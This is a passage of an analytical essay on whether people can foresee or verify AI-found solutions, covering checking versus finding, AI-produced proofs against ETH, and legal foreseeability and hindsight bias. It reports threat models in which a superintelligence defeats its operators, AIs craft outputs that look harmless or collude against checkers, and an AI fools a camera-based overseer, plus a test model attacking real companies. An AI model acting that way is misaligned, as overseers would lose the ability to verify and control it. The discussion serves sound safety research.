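The study was small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They mention that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied equally strange puzzles with unrelated ideas could have tested this, but the study had none. Kramnik was already familiar with AlphaZero's style because he had co-written the 2022 paper.

The first round is in some ways better evidence of what people can conceive than the improvement after teaching. Before any teaching, the players found a quarter of the moves, although the researchers had picked the concepts for being absent from human games. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds that in the last round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so they had thought of the solution and rejected it. Finding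 the right move doesn't always mean finding the whole idea, though. One player chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero but missed the quiet queen move that followed.

Humans could grasp the concepts that the players learned, but the researchers had selected those concepts because they were easy to teach to another program. The study therefore provides little evidence about the 97.6% of concepts that the researchers threw out. Some of those may have been too difficult for anyone to learn, while others may have been useless or relevant to only one position.

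### What it would take to show that a solution is out of reach

To show that a useful solution is beyond human conception, someone would first have to specify the description, the time and aids available, and the number of people involved. They would then have to show that nobody could think of the solution and understand it within those limits, which is much harder than showing that nobody has done so.

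A proof that no human could conceive a design might start from the design's length. Someone who read 250 words a minute for a whole working life would read about 1.2 billion words. If the shortest full description of a design were longer than that, no one person could take it in. But it is usually impossible to prove that a description is the shortest. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a length such that the axioms cannot prove that any particular string requires a program longer than that. Even when a program is short, a person may not be able to grasp its output, as the tablebases show.

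Even without a proof, experiments could provide strong evidence that no human could conceive of a particular solution. Researchers would need a solution that demonstrably works, such as a machine that does its job every time. They would have to give able people plenty of time, try several ways of explaining the solution, and find that none of these people could say what it consisted of. It would help to know why they failed, for example that understanding the design requires keeping a hundred interacting parts in mind at once. Even then, a better teacher or notation might change the result, just as long division is easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones.

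People's failure to find a solution so far is much weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that a solution is humanly conceivable, and that if it is, past searches had a 10% chance of finding it. Their failure lowers the probability that it is conceivable only from 50% to about 47%. The drop would be larger if thousands of people had searched for decades in the right places, but a confident consensus can discourage people from searching there, as may have happened with ETH.

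## Recognizing a solution once it is shown

A person who could never have found a solution may still be able to check it, as with the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. If people could check everything a powerful AI proposed, it would matter much less that they had not foreseen it, because they could use the good plans and throw the rest away. But people sometimes need more than the plan itself to tell whether it is good:

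- A solution is *recognizable on inspection* if the observer, on seeing it before anyone uses it, can tell that it works.
- It is *recognizable with an explanation* if the observer can tell this beforehand, but only after learning some further facts.
- It is *recognizable after use* if the observer can tell that it worked only from its results.
- It is *certified* if it has passed a check that the observer trusts, although the observer does not understand why it works.

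A solution "works" if it achieves the stated task. It can do that and still cause harm elsewhere, so recognizing that a solution works doesn't establish that it is safe.

### The air conditioner

In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, someone in the 11th century wants to cool a house. If a neighbor suggested running cold river water over the surfaces in the rooms, the householder would see at once why that might help. A sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody can run the machine or explain it, so the example tests only whether someone can recognize a solution by looking at it.

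Suppose a visitor is allowed to explain the sketch. The machine compresses a vapor until it is hot, lets it give off heat outdoors and turn into a liquid, and then lets the liquid evaporate indoors, which draws heat out of the room. The householder knows that wet skin feels cold in a breeze, so the part about evaporation is easy to believe and test. Electricity would take much longer to explain. A fraud could tell a convincing story about a useless box, so an explanation is good evidence only if the householder can check at least some of it independently.

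If the visitor has brought a working machine, the householder can switch it on and feel cold air within minutes, without understanding the physics. But this test reveals only the effects that someone looks for. Many refrigerators of the 1920s contained poisonous gases, and leaks killed people. Manufacturers replaced these gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which do not burn and are much less toxic. The new machines cooled well for more than 40 years before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.

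Finally, the householder might buy the machine because a trusted craftsman had tested it. Most people today buy air conditioners roughly this way. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record. A safety record is a certificate that comes from earlier flights, so the first passengers have none to rely on.

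### Strong cognitive uncontainability

An agent is *strongly uncontainable* in a domain if it knows facts that people do not, and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognize in advance as successful. The test is to show people the exact strategy and ask how likely it is to work. For example, with invented figures, the householder might give the sketch a 1% chance of cooling the house, but a 90% chance after a month of lessons about gases and electricity. Vingean unpredictability is a weaker condition. A chess player may fail to predict Deep Blue's move but see its point once it is played.

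People understand some domains poorly, which is one reason to expect strongly uncontainable agents. Human psychology is complicated, and tricks that exploit it have often surprised people. In *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky mentions optical illusions, hypnosis and afterimages as signs of how little people know about their own brains. He expects that a superintelligence could defeat its operators with a strategy they would not understand even if they saw it.

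History also gives us reason to doubt that we would recognize every solution we were shown. People in the 10th century would not have recognized many of the 20th century's best solutions, although their brains were much the same as ours. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first generation to know all the laws of nature that matter.

People do, however, know some domains very well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemical reactions precisely and know how they follow from the behavior of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary, nonradioactive chemicals. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of other civilizations in such a large universe. It is weak evidence against unknown physics that allows travel faster than light, because such travel would make it even harder to explain why nobody has arrived.

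Whether people can recognize a solution once it is shown probably varies by domain. Engineers could check most of an AI's design for a bridge made of familiar steel, but they would be less able to predict how a carefully worded message would affect its readers. The historical argument is also weaker if explanations are allowed. A 10th-century baby who grew up today could become a refrigeration engineer, so what people lacked then was knowledge that someone could have taught them. But an operator who has only days to approve a plan can't spend three years learning enough to understand it.

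### Why checking can be easier than finding

Computer scientists can say exactly how checking differs from finding because they define success exactly. Here is a small example of 3-SAT, with four true-or-false variables and seven conditions that all have to hold:

(a or b or c)
(a or b or not c)
(a or not b or d)
(not b or c or not d)
(not a or b or d)
(not a or not c or not d)
(not a or not b or d)

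There are 16 possible settings, and someone with no better method might have to try most of them. If a friend suggests making a false and the other three true, checking takes a few seconds. The variable b satisfies the first two conditions, d the third and c the fourth, and the last three hold because a is false. (The only other solution makes a and d true and the other two false.)

The difference in work between checking a solution and finding one grows quickly with the size of the problem. With 100 variables and 500 conditions, a checker needs to look up at most 1,500 values, but there are about 10^30 settings to search. Cleverer methods avoid most of that search in many cases. Whether finding a solution must be slow in general is the P versus NP question, and nobody has proved that it must.

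Checking is this easy because the seven conditions are the whole definition of success. The checker does not have to consider effects of the setting that the list leaves out, or wait to see what happens.

Confirming that a formula has no solution is much harder. The friend can no longer point to a single setting, and nobody knows how to give a short proof for every such formula. The statement "this plan has no disastrous side effects" is of this harder kind because it covers everything the plan might do, while showing that a plan is dangerous only requires finding one disaster it might cause.

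### The dispute over plans in the world

Many everyday examples support Paul Christiano's view that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research and development. A manager can see that a new chip runs faster without being able to design one, and a referee can follow a paper that would have taken them years to write. AI systems could also help by pointing out flaws in proposals, since confirming a flaw is usually easier than discovering it.

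John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, disputed the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks many people get this intuition from problems in NP, such as 3-SAT. But NP is defined, roughly, as the set of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so these examples don't show that checking is easy in general.

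Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually halts. Such a program is easy to write, since it can print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

One reply is that a checker does not have to judge every program. An employer could require programmers to supply a proof that their program halts, and reject any program without one. This would throw out some good programs, but it would make checking easy again. Whether the same policy would work for an AI's plans depends on whether plans with a checkable argument are good enough to be useful.

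Wentworth also gives an example of ordinary people failing to recognize a fault. A portable air conditioner with one hose uses air from the room to carry away its waste heat and blows that air out of the window, so warm air leaks into the house to replace it. A unit with two hoses avoids this by using outdoor air. In a 2022 post about air conditioner ratings on Amazon, Wentworth noted that buyers gave a one-hose unit excellent reviews, and he inferred that people do not fix problems they cannot see. Christiano thought Wentworth was overstating how much the missing hose mattered.

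However large the loss is, buyers can feel that the room is cooler but not how much cooler a second hose would have made it. So even recognition after use can be incomplete unless somebody compares the two designs.

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim than Wentworth, that people cannot check any output powerful enough to save the world. He adds in *AGI Ruin* that nobody could fully verify the plans of an equally clever human who was trying to fool them, and that a smarter machine's plans would be even harder to verify. A system that understands its situation can choose outputs that make it look harmless. Yudkowsky doesn't think people could rely on a second AI to check the first either, because sufficiently advanced systems might strike a deal with each other.

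Christiano takes the problem of deceptive appearances seriously. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners judge its plans by what a camera will show. A plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera would look successful to them, even if the AI knew the diamond was gone.

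Part of the disagreement seems to be about when the checking happens. People in research and development rarely approve a design just by reading it. They build a prototype, run it, and fix what goes wrong, so much of the experience that supports Christiano is of recognizing a good design after trying it. Yudkowsky is asking what people can tell before the first use. The two also have different tasks in mind. Christiano is thinking mostly of contributions to safety research, where a bad idea often only wastes time, while Yudkowsky is thinking of something on the scale of destroying all the world's GPUs. One could consistently think that people can check most contributions to safety research but hardly any plans on that scale.

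### Reading the proof against the exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which most theorists had believed. OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked this and found that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly slower algorithm than the one in OpenAI's paper.

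Understanding the proof took more work. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, the theorist who had long doubted a stronger version of ETH, to lead the work of understanding, verifying and releasing the proof. He recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed ETH in 1999. OpenAI neither paid them nor made them sign a confidentiality agreement, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). Impagliazzo said the first version they received was completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before the release. They still called the result a "claimed refutation" in their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*.

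Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University and Shiva Kintali had each posted another proof. Lance Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that both had sensibly aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest possible algorithm, and he recommends starting with O'Donnell's. About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that ChatGPT had been invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches and for turning sketches into formal arguments.

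So a proof that its first expert readers could not read became, within days, one that other theorists could learn from. This supports Christiano's view and suggests that an unreadable solution may only be badly written. But conditions were unusually good, because the readers were among the best in the field, they had a computer check as well as their own judgment, and nobody had designed the proof to mislead them.

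Anthropic also refuted ETH, with an algorithm that one of its models found on October 16 without human input. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labeled "Human understanding: some parts", although the company's researchers had worked with the model to improve the presentation. Lean checked the result, so a reader can be nearly certain that the algorithm works even though its publishers do not fully understand it.

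People could not have recognized OpenAI's algorithm as a solution by using it, and can know that it works only through a proof. Szeider calculated that the version in the main text tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^(10^10) variables. A faster version in an appendix does the same for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula large enough for the improvement to appear.

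A certificate also covers only the statement someone chose to check. WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026) describes a different OpenAI proof, about multiplying grids of numbers, that may contain the answer to a question from the 1970s. OpenAI had not mentioned this, and researchers noticed it while reading the proof. Such an answer would be welcome, but people who relied on the certificate alone would have missed it, and they could have missed an unwelcome result just as easily.

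For ETH, theorists also had to work out what else the result changed. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published results relied on the hypothesis. They show how to rebuild many of them, in a somewhat weaker form, on a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not refute.

### Trusting proofs that nobody has read

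Many experts now accept a result first and read the proof later, if at all. Henry Yuen proved a theorem in quantum computing in 2016 and always meant to come back to a stronger version, which OpenAI has now proved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the proof is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version, but says it will take time to digest. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow admits he can't get excited about reading the new AI proofs. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line per second without sleep would take more than six months.

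Reading every line does not guarantee understanding either. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked each step. When he began to present it, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof instead of the details, and Fortnow could not explain it. More recently, a computer scientist described in *Even more on AI and math* an AI's solution to an open problem the writer had posed. The proof was only a little over seven pages long and in the writer's research area, but the writer struggled to see the idea behind it or to keep all its notation in mind.

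For someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, a computer check may be better than a human reader. A peer-reviewed journal recently published an article claiming to prove that P differs from NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the article falls far short of a proof because it makes an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms. Reviewers evidently let the article through, but the proof checker Lean would not have accepted a proof with a missing step. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, argue that people must nevertheless remain responsible for understanding results and standing behind them.

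Careful human checking can still succeed without a formal proof. When an OpenAI model found a new arrangement of points in the plane with unusually many pairs exactly one unit apart, the company asked a group of mathematicians to verify the argument. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that they worked from an edited version of the model's reasoning, and that one of them, Will Sawin, has since improved on the construction. His improvement is stronger evidence that the mathematicians understood the idea than their approval alone.

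### Judging research before anyone has done it

Most proposals outside mathematics have no exact definition of success, so people have to rely on judgment. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto have compared judgments of research ideas with what happened when people tried them. In their paper *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers in language processing rated ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human experts' but slightly less feasible.

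*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from a human or the AI. After execution, the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier advantage disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

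The second round of reviews still depended on judgment, and a good idea can fail if it is carried out badly. But the researchers assigned the ideas at random, so poor execution should have affected both groups about equally. It seems that the AI's proposals had weaknesses that reviewers could not see in the written proposals but that emerged over 100 hours of work, which is what we would expect if Wentworth's argument is right.

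### When recognition comes too late

The reviewers in that experiment recognized the weaker ideas only after someone had tried them, which did little harm because a failed project wastes a few weeks of work. When an action cannot be undone, recognizing the mistake afterward is too late. This point is central to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He thinks people could probably work out how to build a safe superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists usually do, but that a fatal error on the first serious attempt would leave nobody to learn from it.

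Small trials can let some of the recognition happen earlier when they resemble full-scale use in the ways that matter, but people may not know in advance which ways those are. Testing one refrigerator in a kitchen would never have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, because the harm came from the combined leakage of many machines.

Reviewers also need to be more reliable when mistakes can't be reversed. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, 10 of them harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones, so one gets through. That is a good safety record if people can reverse the plan's effects, but a complete failure if the plan would kill everyone. Reviewers will probably catch fewer than 90% if the AI searches for plans they will approve, because the search will favor harmful plans with flaws they tend to miss.

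A certificate is available before use, but it has to cover harm as well as success. Programmers can sometimes prove that software will never write outside its own memory, because they can define that kind of harm exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of serious harm for a plan that affects people, markets and the atmosphere. If nobody could undo such a plan, people would have to recognize that it was safe by inspecting it or by following an explanation they could check themselves.

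## Tests of foreseeability in law, and the effect of hindsight

For nearly two centuries, courts have decided whether people who realized too late that a plan was harmful should have foreseen the harm. Patent offices ask a similar question about inventions. Both have to specify whose foresight counts, because the answer can determine who pays for the damage or who owns the invention.

### The reasonable person

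In negligence law, the observer is a *reasonable person*, an imaginary member of the public who takes sensible care. A defendant is negligent if a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution against a foreseeable harm and the defendant did not. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving.

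The classic case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (England, 1837). The defendant built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbor warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it, and then built a chimney inside the stack. The stack caught fire and burned down the neighbor's property. The defendant argued that he had not been intelligent enough to foresee the fire. The court made him pay anyway, because a reasonable person would have known the danger. A harm can therefore be foreseeable in law even if the person who caused it could not have foreseen it.

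How probable the harm must be depends on what it would cost to prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula, under which a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. The threshold e in the definition of "foreseeable" becomes B/L. Suppose a fire would cause $1 million of damage. A $500 screen that prevents it is worth buying if the probability of a fire is above 1 in 2,000, but a $50,000 sprinkler system is worth buying only if the probability is above 1 in 20.

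Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and some reject numbers altogether. Rane describes a Nevada criminal trial in which the judge told the jury that proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's supreme court overruled the judge in 1983, calling the concept "inherently qualitative".

### The person having ordinary skill in the art

United States patent law uses a more expert observer. Nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", where "art" means the technical field. Courts assume that this person has only ordinary ability but knows all the relevant earlier work, or *prior art*, which no real engineer does.

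The leading case is *KSR v. Teleflex*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2007. Teleflex controlled a patent on an accelerator pedal that drivers could move closer or farther away, with an electronic sensor attached near a fixed pivot. It sued a rival, KSR, for adding a sensor to an adjustable pedal. The Court's opinion, available on the World Intellectual Property Organization's website, describes earlier patents with similar features. The Asano patent covered an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and the Smith patent recommended putting the sensor on a fixed part of the assembly so that its wires would not wear out. The patent office had not considered Asano when it approved Teleflex's patent.

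The trial court defined the observer as someone with a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, who was familiar with pedal control systems. It ruled that the design was obvious to this person. The appeals court disagreed because it required evidence of a specific reason to combine the earlier designs, and Asano's inventor had been working on a different problem.

The Supreme Court thought this was too rigid. It wrote, in a passage quoted in *Nonobviousness in the Twenty-First Century*, that a person of ordinary skill is also a person "of ordinary creativity, not an ...". According to FindLaw's summary, the Court found KSR's evidence convincing and ruled against Teleflex. The courts disagreed mainly about how much imagination the observer would apply to earlier designs, rather than about the observer's training or which designs existed.

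A patent court judges obviousness by asking whether a skilled person with the same problem would have arrived at the design. This is not quite the same as asking whether experts could have predicted the design, because the court does not ask how probable anyone would have thought it that a competitor would choose it.

### The most advanced accessible knowledge

European product liability law sets a much more demanding standard of foreseeability. A 1985 directive requires producers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the producers were not at fault. Most member states allow a *development-risk defence*, which lets a producer escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

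The United Kingdom's version of the defence referred to a producer of similar products who "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into a negligence test. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) because nothing showed that British courts would apply the wrong test. But it confirmed that the test should be based on the most advanced knowledge in any industry, provided that this knowledge was accessible.

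Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, the court's adviser in the case, wrote that if even one isolated scientist has warned of a hazard, the manufacturer no longer faces an unforeseeable risk. He made an exception for a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region, because he thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about it. The English judgment *A & Others v National Blood Authority* (2001) quotes his opinion at length and treats it as the state of the law.

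This is close to the any-expert rule, with the added condition that the expert's view must be in circulation. Ryan Williams's slides doubting SETH would probably have met it. The Manchurian example is less convincing now, because a manufacturer could find and translate the article in seconds with a search engine and machine translation. Mr Justice Burton, the judge in the English case, doubted the example in 2001 because Manchuria might be renowned for the product in question, such as yoghurt. According to legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, he preferred to apply the exception to unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory. On that reading, a danger that one AI company had discovered and kept secret might not count against its competitors.

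Burton's case concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfused blood or blood products. About one bag in a hundred carried the infection. Doctors knew about the risk, but patients generally did not. The patients' ignorance mattered because, under the same law, a product is defective if it is less safe than a second observer, the public, is entitled to expect. Burton found that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. He also rejected the development-risk defence, because the producers knew that some bags would be infected, even if they could not tell which.

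A Dutch court had decided differently in 1999. A patient had caught HIV from blood that had passed screening because the donor's infection was too recent for the test to detect. The court found the blood defective but accepted the development-risk defence. The two courts may have differed because one treated the defect as the general risk of infected blood, which was already known, and the other treated it as the infection in a particular bag, which could not be detected.

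*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the old rules for products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product and keeps the development-risk defence, but extends the relevant time to include the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance because it can send out updates. An AI company may therefore become liable for a defect that nobody could have found at launch, if researchers publish a way to find it while the company can still update the system.

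### The wording of AI laws

Laws written specifically for AI also use the word "foreseeable", but they are less clear about whose foresight counts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior, or from interaction with other systems. The definition repeats "reasonably foreseeable" without specifying to whom. It also would not clearly cover an AI that did its intended job in a harmful way nobody expected. A separate duty to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended covers that case better. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the main starting date for these duties, but the European Commission proposed in November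 2025 to postpone them.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most capable AI models. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve conduct of a listed kind:

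- giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 also does not specify to whom a risk must be foreseeable, but it does settle how specifically the risk must be foreseen. A developer has to consider whether a model might evade the developer's control, without having to predict how. The outcome of a case could still depend on whose foresight counts. If only one obscure paper had described a danger, that danger would be foreseeable to Tesauro's observer but perhaps not to a reasonable developer.

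### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Courts have long accepted that people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing the details. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, a Mississippi case from 1949, a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat with gasoline-soaked fur ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable, even though nobody could reasonably have foreseen the burning rat, because an explosion is a foreseeable result of using gasoline near a flame.

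Rane applies the same reasoning to AI. If people know that certain models behave unexpectedly, erratic behavior is a foreseeable risk, whatever form it takes. Companies should therefore deploy such models only with reasonable precautions, if at all. Rane makes an exception for systems that work only on a Go board or in a protein-folding simulation, where solutions outside the human range are useful and generally harmless.

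A more specific version of the argument concerns lawyers. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court opinions ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers in several early cases like this said they had not known that an AI could invent sources. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. They analyze a simplified model of one component of a language model, in which the output flips from sound legal reasoning to invention at a step they can calculate. Since they chose the model's few numbers for illustration, their analysis shows how such a flip could happen but not when it will happen in a commercial system. Bar association guidance issued since 2024 is stronger evidence of foreseeability. A lawyer's claim of ignorance may have been believable in early 2023, but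 it is much less believable now.

Other legal scholars think that some AI behavior really is unforeseeable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that existing law cannot deal properly with such cases, and that imposing strict liability just to hold somebody responsible would discourage innovation. They propose a fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate victims who have little chance of winning in court.

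Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry about AI systems that delegate work to other AI systems. In their example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and it launches several more AIs that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was lawful and broad, so it is poor evidence that the user foresaw the copying. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine the system's goals, predictions and safeguards for evidence about the people who designed and used it.

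Rane's argument is also open to the objection that it makes nearly everything foreseeable. Almost any harm an AI causes could be described as "the AI did something unexpected". If that description is enough to make a harm foreseeable, foreseeability no longer limits liability, although limiting liability is one of its main purposes in law. The same reasoning would make every act of a dog or an employee foreseeable, since both are known to do unexpected things.

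In practice, courts have required a narrower kind of harm to be foreseeable. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, where sparks from welding set it alight and a wharf burned. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the company operating the ship did not have to pay the wharf's owners, because it could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water. In 1966 the Privy Council ruled the other way on a claim over two ships damaged in the same fire, on evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk of fire. The second ruling relied on a better-informed observer, and it accepted a lower likelihood of harm because stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

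A description of a harm is narrow enough to be useful if it suggests a precaution. "Gasoline may explode near a flame" suggests that a company should clean its machines with something else. "The AI may behave erratically" suggests little more than supervising the AI or not using it. "A model in a hacking exercise may attack real companies if it can reach the internet" would have given the designers in the 2026 test incidents a reason to check the connection. The argument from kinds is therefore strong when harms are described this specifically and weak when they are described only as surprises.

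### Hindsight bias

Legal tests of foreseeability depend on what people could have foreseen, but judges and juries usually apply them after the harm has happened. In *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 case about police use of force, the US Supreme Court told courts to judge an officer's decision as a reasonable officer would have seen it at the time, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". Psychologists have found that people are bad at setting hindsight aside. They tend to judge an outcome as more predictable once they know it, which is called *hindsight bias*.

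The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975. In the first, people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about 34% on average. Another group was told that the British had won and asked how likely this had been given the facts in the account, and they gave it about 57%. Fischhoff falsely told other groups that one of the other outcomes had occurred, and they also gave higher probabilities to the outcome they had heard. The average for a Gurkha victory, for example, rose from about 21% to 38%. The facts in the account therefore cannot be the only reason the real outcome seemed likelier to people who had been told it.

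In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as others who did not know it had answered. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, and seemed largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. They later asked the students to recall their answers. Most overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

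The average effect of hindsight across many studies is modest. In 1991 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. If the judgments follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't.

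A small shift in the estimated probability of harm can change a verdict when the estimate is close to the threshold for negligence. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. They told a second group that the city had decided against the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of that group found the city negligent.

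The effect was even larger in an experiment on patents that the law professor Gregory Mandel published in 2006. Participants acted as jurors and read about an invention, such as a way of teaching people to throw different baseball pitches. Some learned only about the earlier technology and the problem to solve, while others also learned the inventor's solution. In the first group, 24% thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with 76% in the second. In another scenario, about a fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 59%. Telling participants to avoid hindsight did little to reduce the effect.

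Part of Mandel's gap may have a different cause. The second group had a particular solution to judge, and the first did not. Seeing an idea can make it seem obvious even if nobody says that it worked. With emergent misalignment, however, researchers saw the real results among other possibilities, without knowing which were real, and still found them surprising.

It can also be reasonable to change one's mind after an outcome. Someone who hears that a bridge has collapsed has good reason to think it was weaker than it looked. But the collapse does not show that an engineer who inspected the bridge the day before could have known this. The best evidence of what the engineer could have known is a record from before the collapse, such as an inspection report. Patent courts use similar evidence when they consider whether others had tried and failed to solve the problem. AI companies also create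 such records when they write down the risks they foresee before releasing a model, as the EU and California laws expect some of them to do.

### Measuring foreseeability without hindsight

Researchers who want to know whether people could have foreseen an AI's solution can avoid hindsight by collecting the forecasts first. A reasonable procedure would have six steps:

1. **Choose the tasks before running the AI.** Otherwise the researchers may pick the tasks with the strangest solutions.
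2. **Write down the terms.** These are the observer, the information, the time allowed, the level of description and the threshold.
3. **Collect open forecasts and seal them.** The first group takes an open test, naming its own solutions, and a third party keeps the answers so that nobody can revise them.
4. **Run the AI and match its solution to the forecasts.** The judges who do the matching should compare the forecasts with several solutions without knowing which one is the AI's. If they know, they may be too generous to a vague forecast.
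5. **Run a closed test.** A second group, which has not seen the result, gives probabilities to a list that mixes the true solution with plausible alternatives. All of them should be capable of doing the job, and should be described in the same style and detail.
6. **Score the forecasts.** The rule should reward people for stating their real probabilities, and the researchers should compare the score with that of blind guessing.

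Researchers can measure the hindsight bias with a third group. Its members get the same list as the second group, learn which solution the AI chose, and say what probability they would have given it beforehand.

In this invented example, an AI has to cut a frozen-food warehouse's electricity bill by 20%. The observers are refrigeration engineers, who get half an hour, the building plans and a year of bills. The description must say what will change and how, and the threshold is 10%. The AI decides to chill the freezers further at night, when power is cheap, so that the compressors can be switched off during the expensive afternoon hours.

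In the open test, four of 20 engineers give this solution 30%, two give it 20%, and the other 14 do not mention it. If we count those 14 as zero, the average is (4 × 30 + 2 × 20)/20 = 8%, which is below the threshold. The solution therefore fails under the averaging rule, but it passes under the any-expert rule because six engineers give it at least 20%. Suppose the average for the coarser description "use more power when it is cheap" is 22%. Described that way, the solution is foreseeable under both rules.

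Another 20 engineers take the closed test, and 20 more get the hindsight version.

| Group | What the engineers have | Average probability for the AI's solution |
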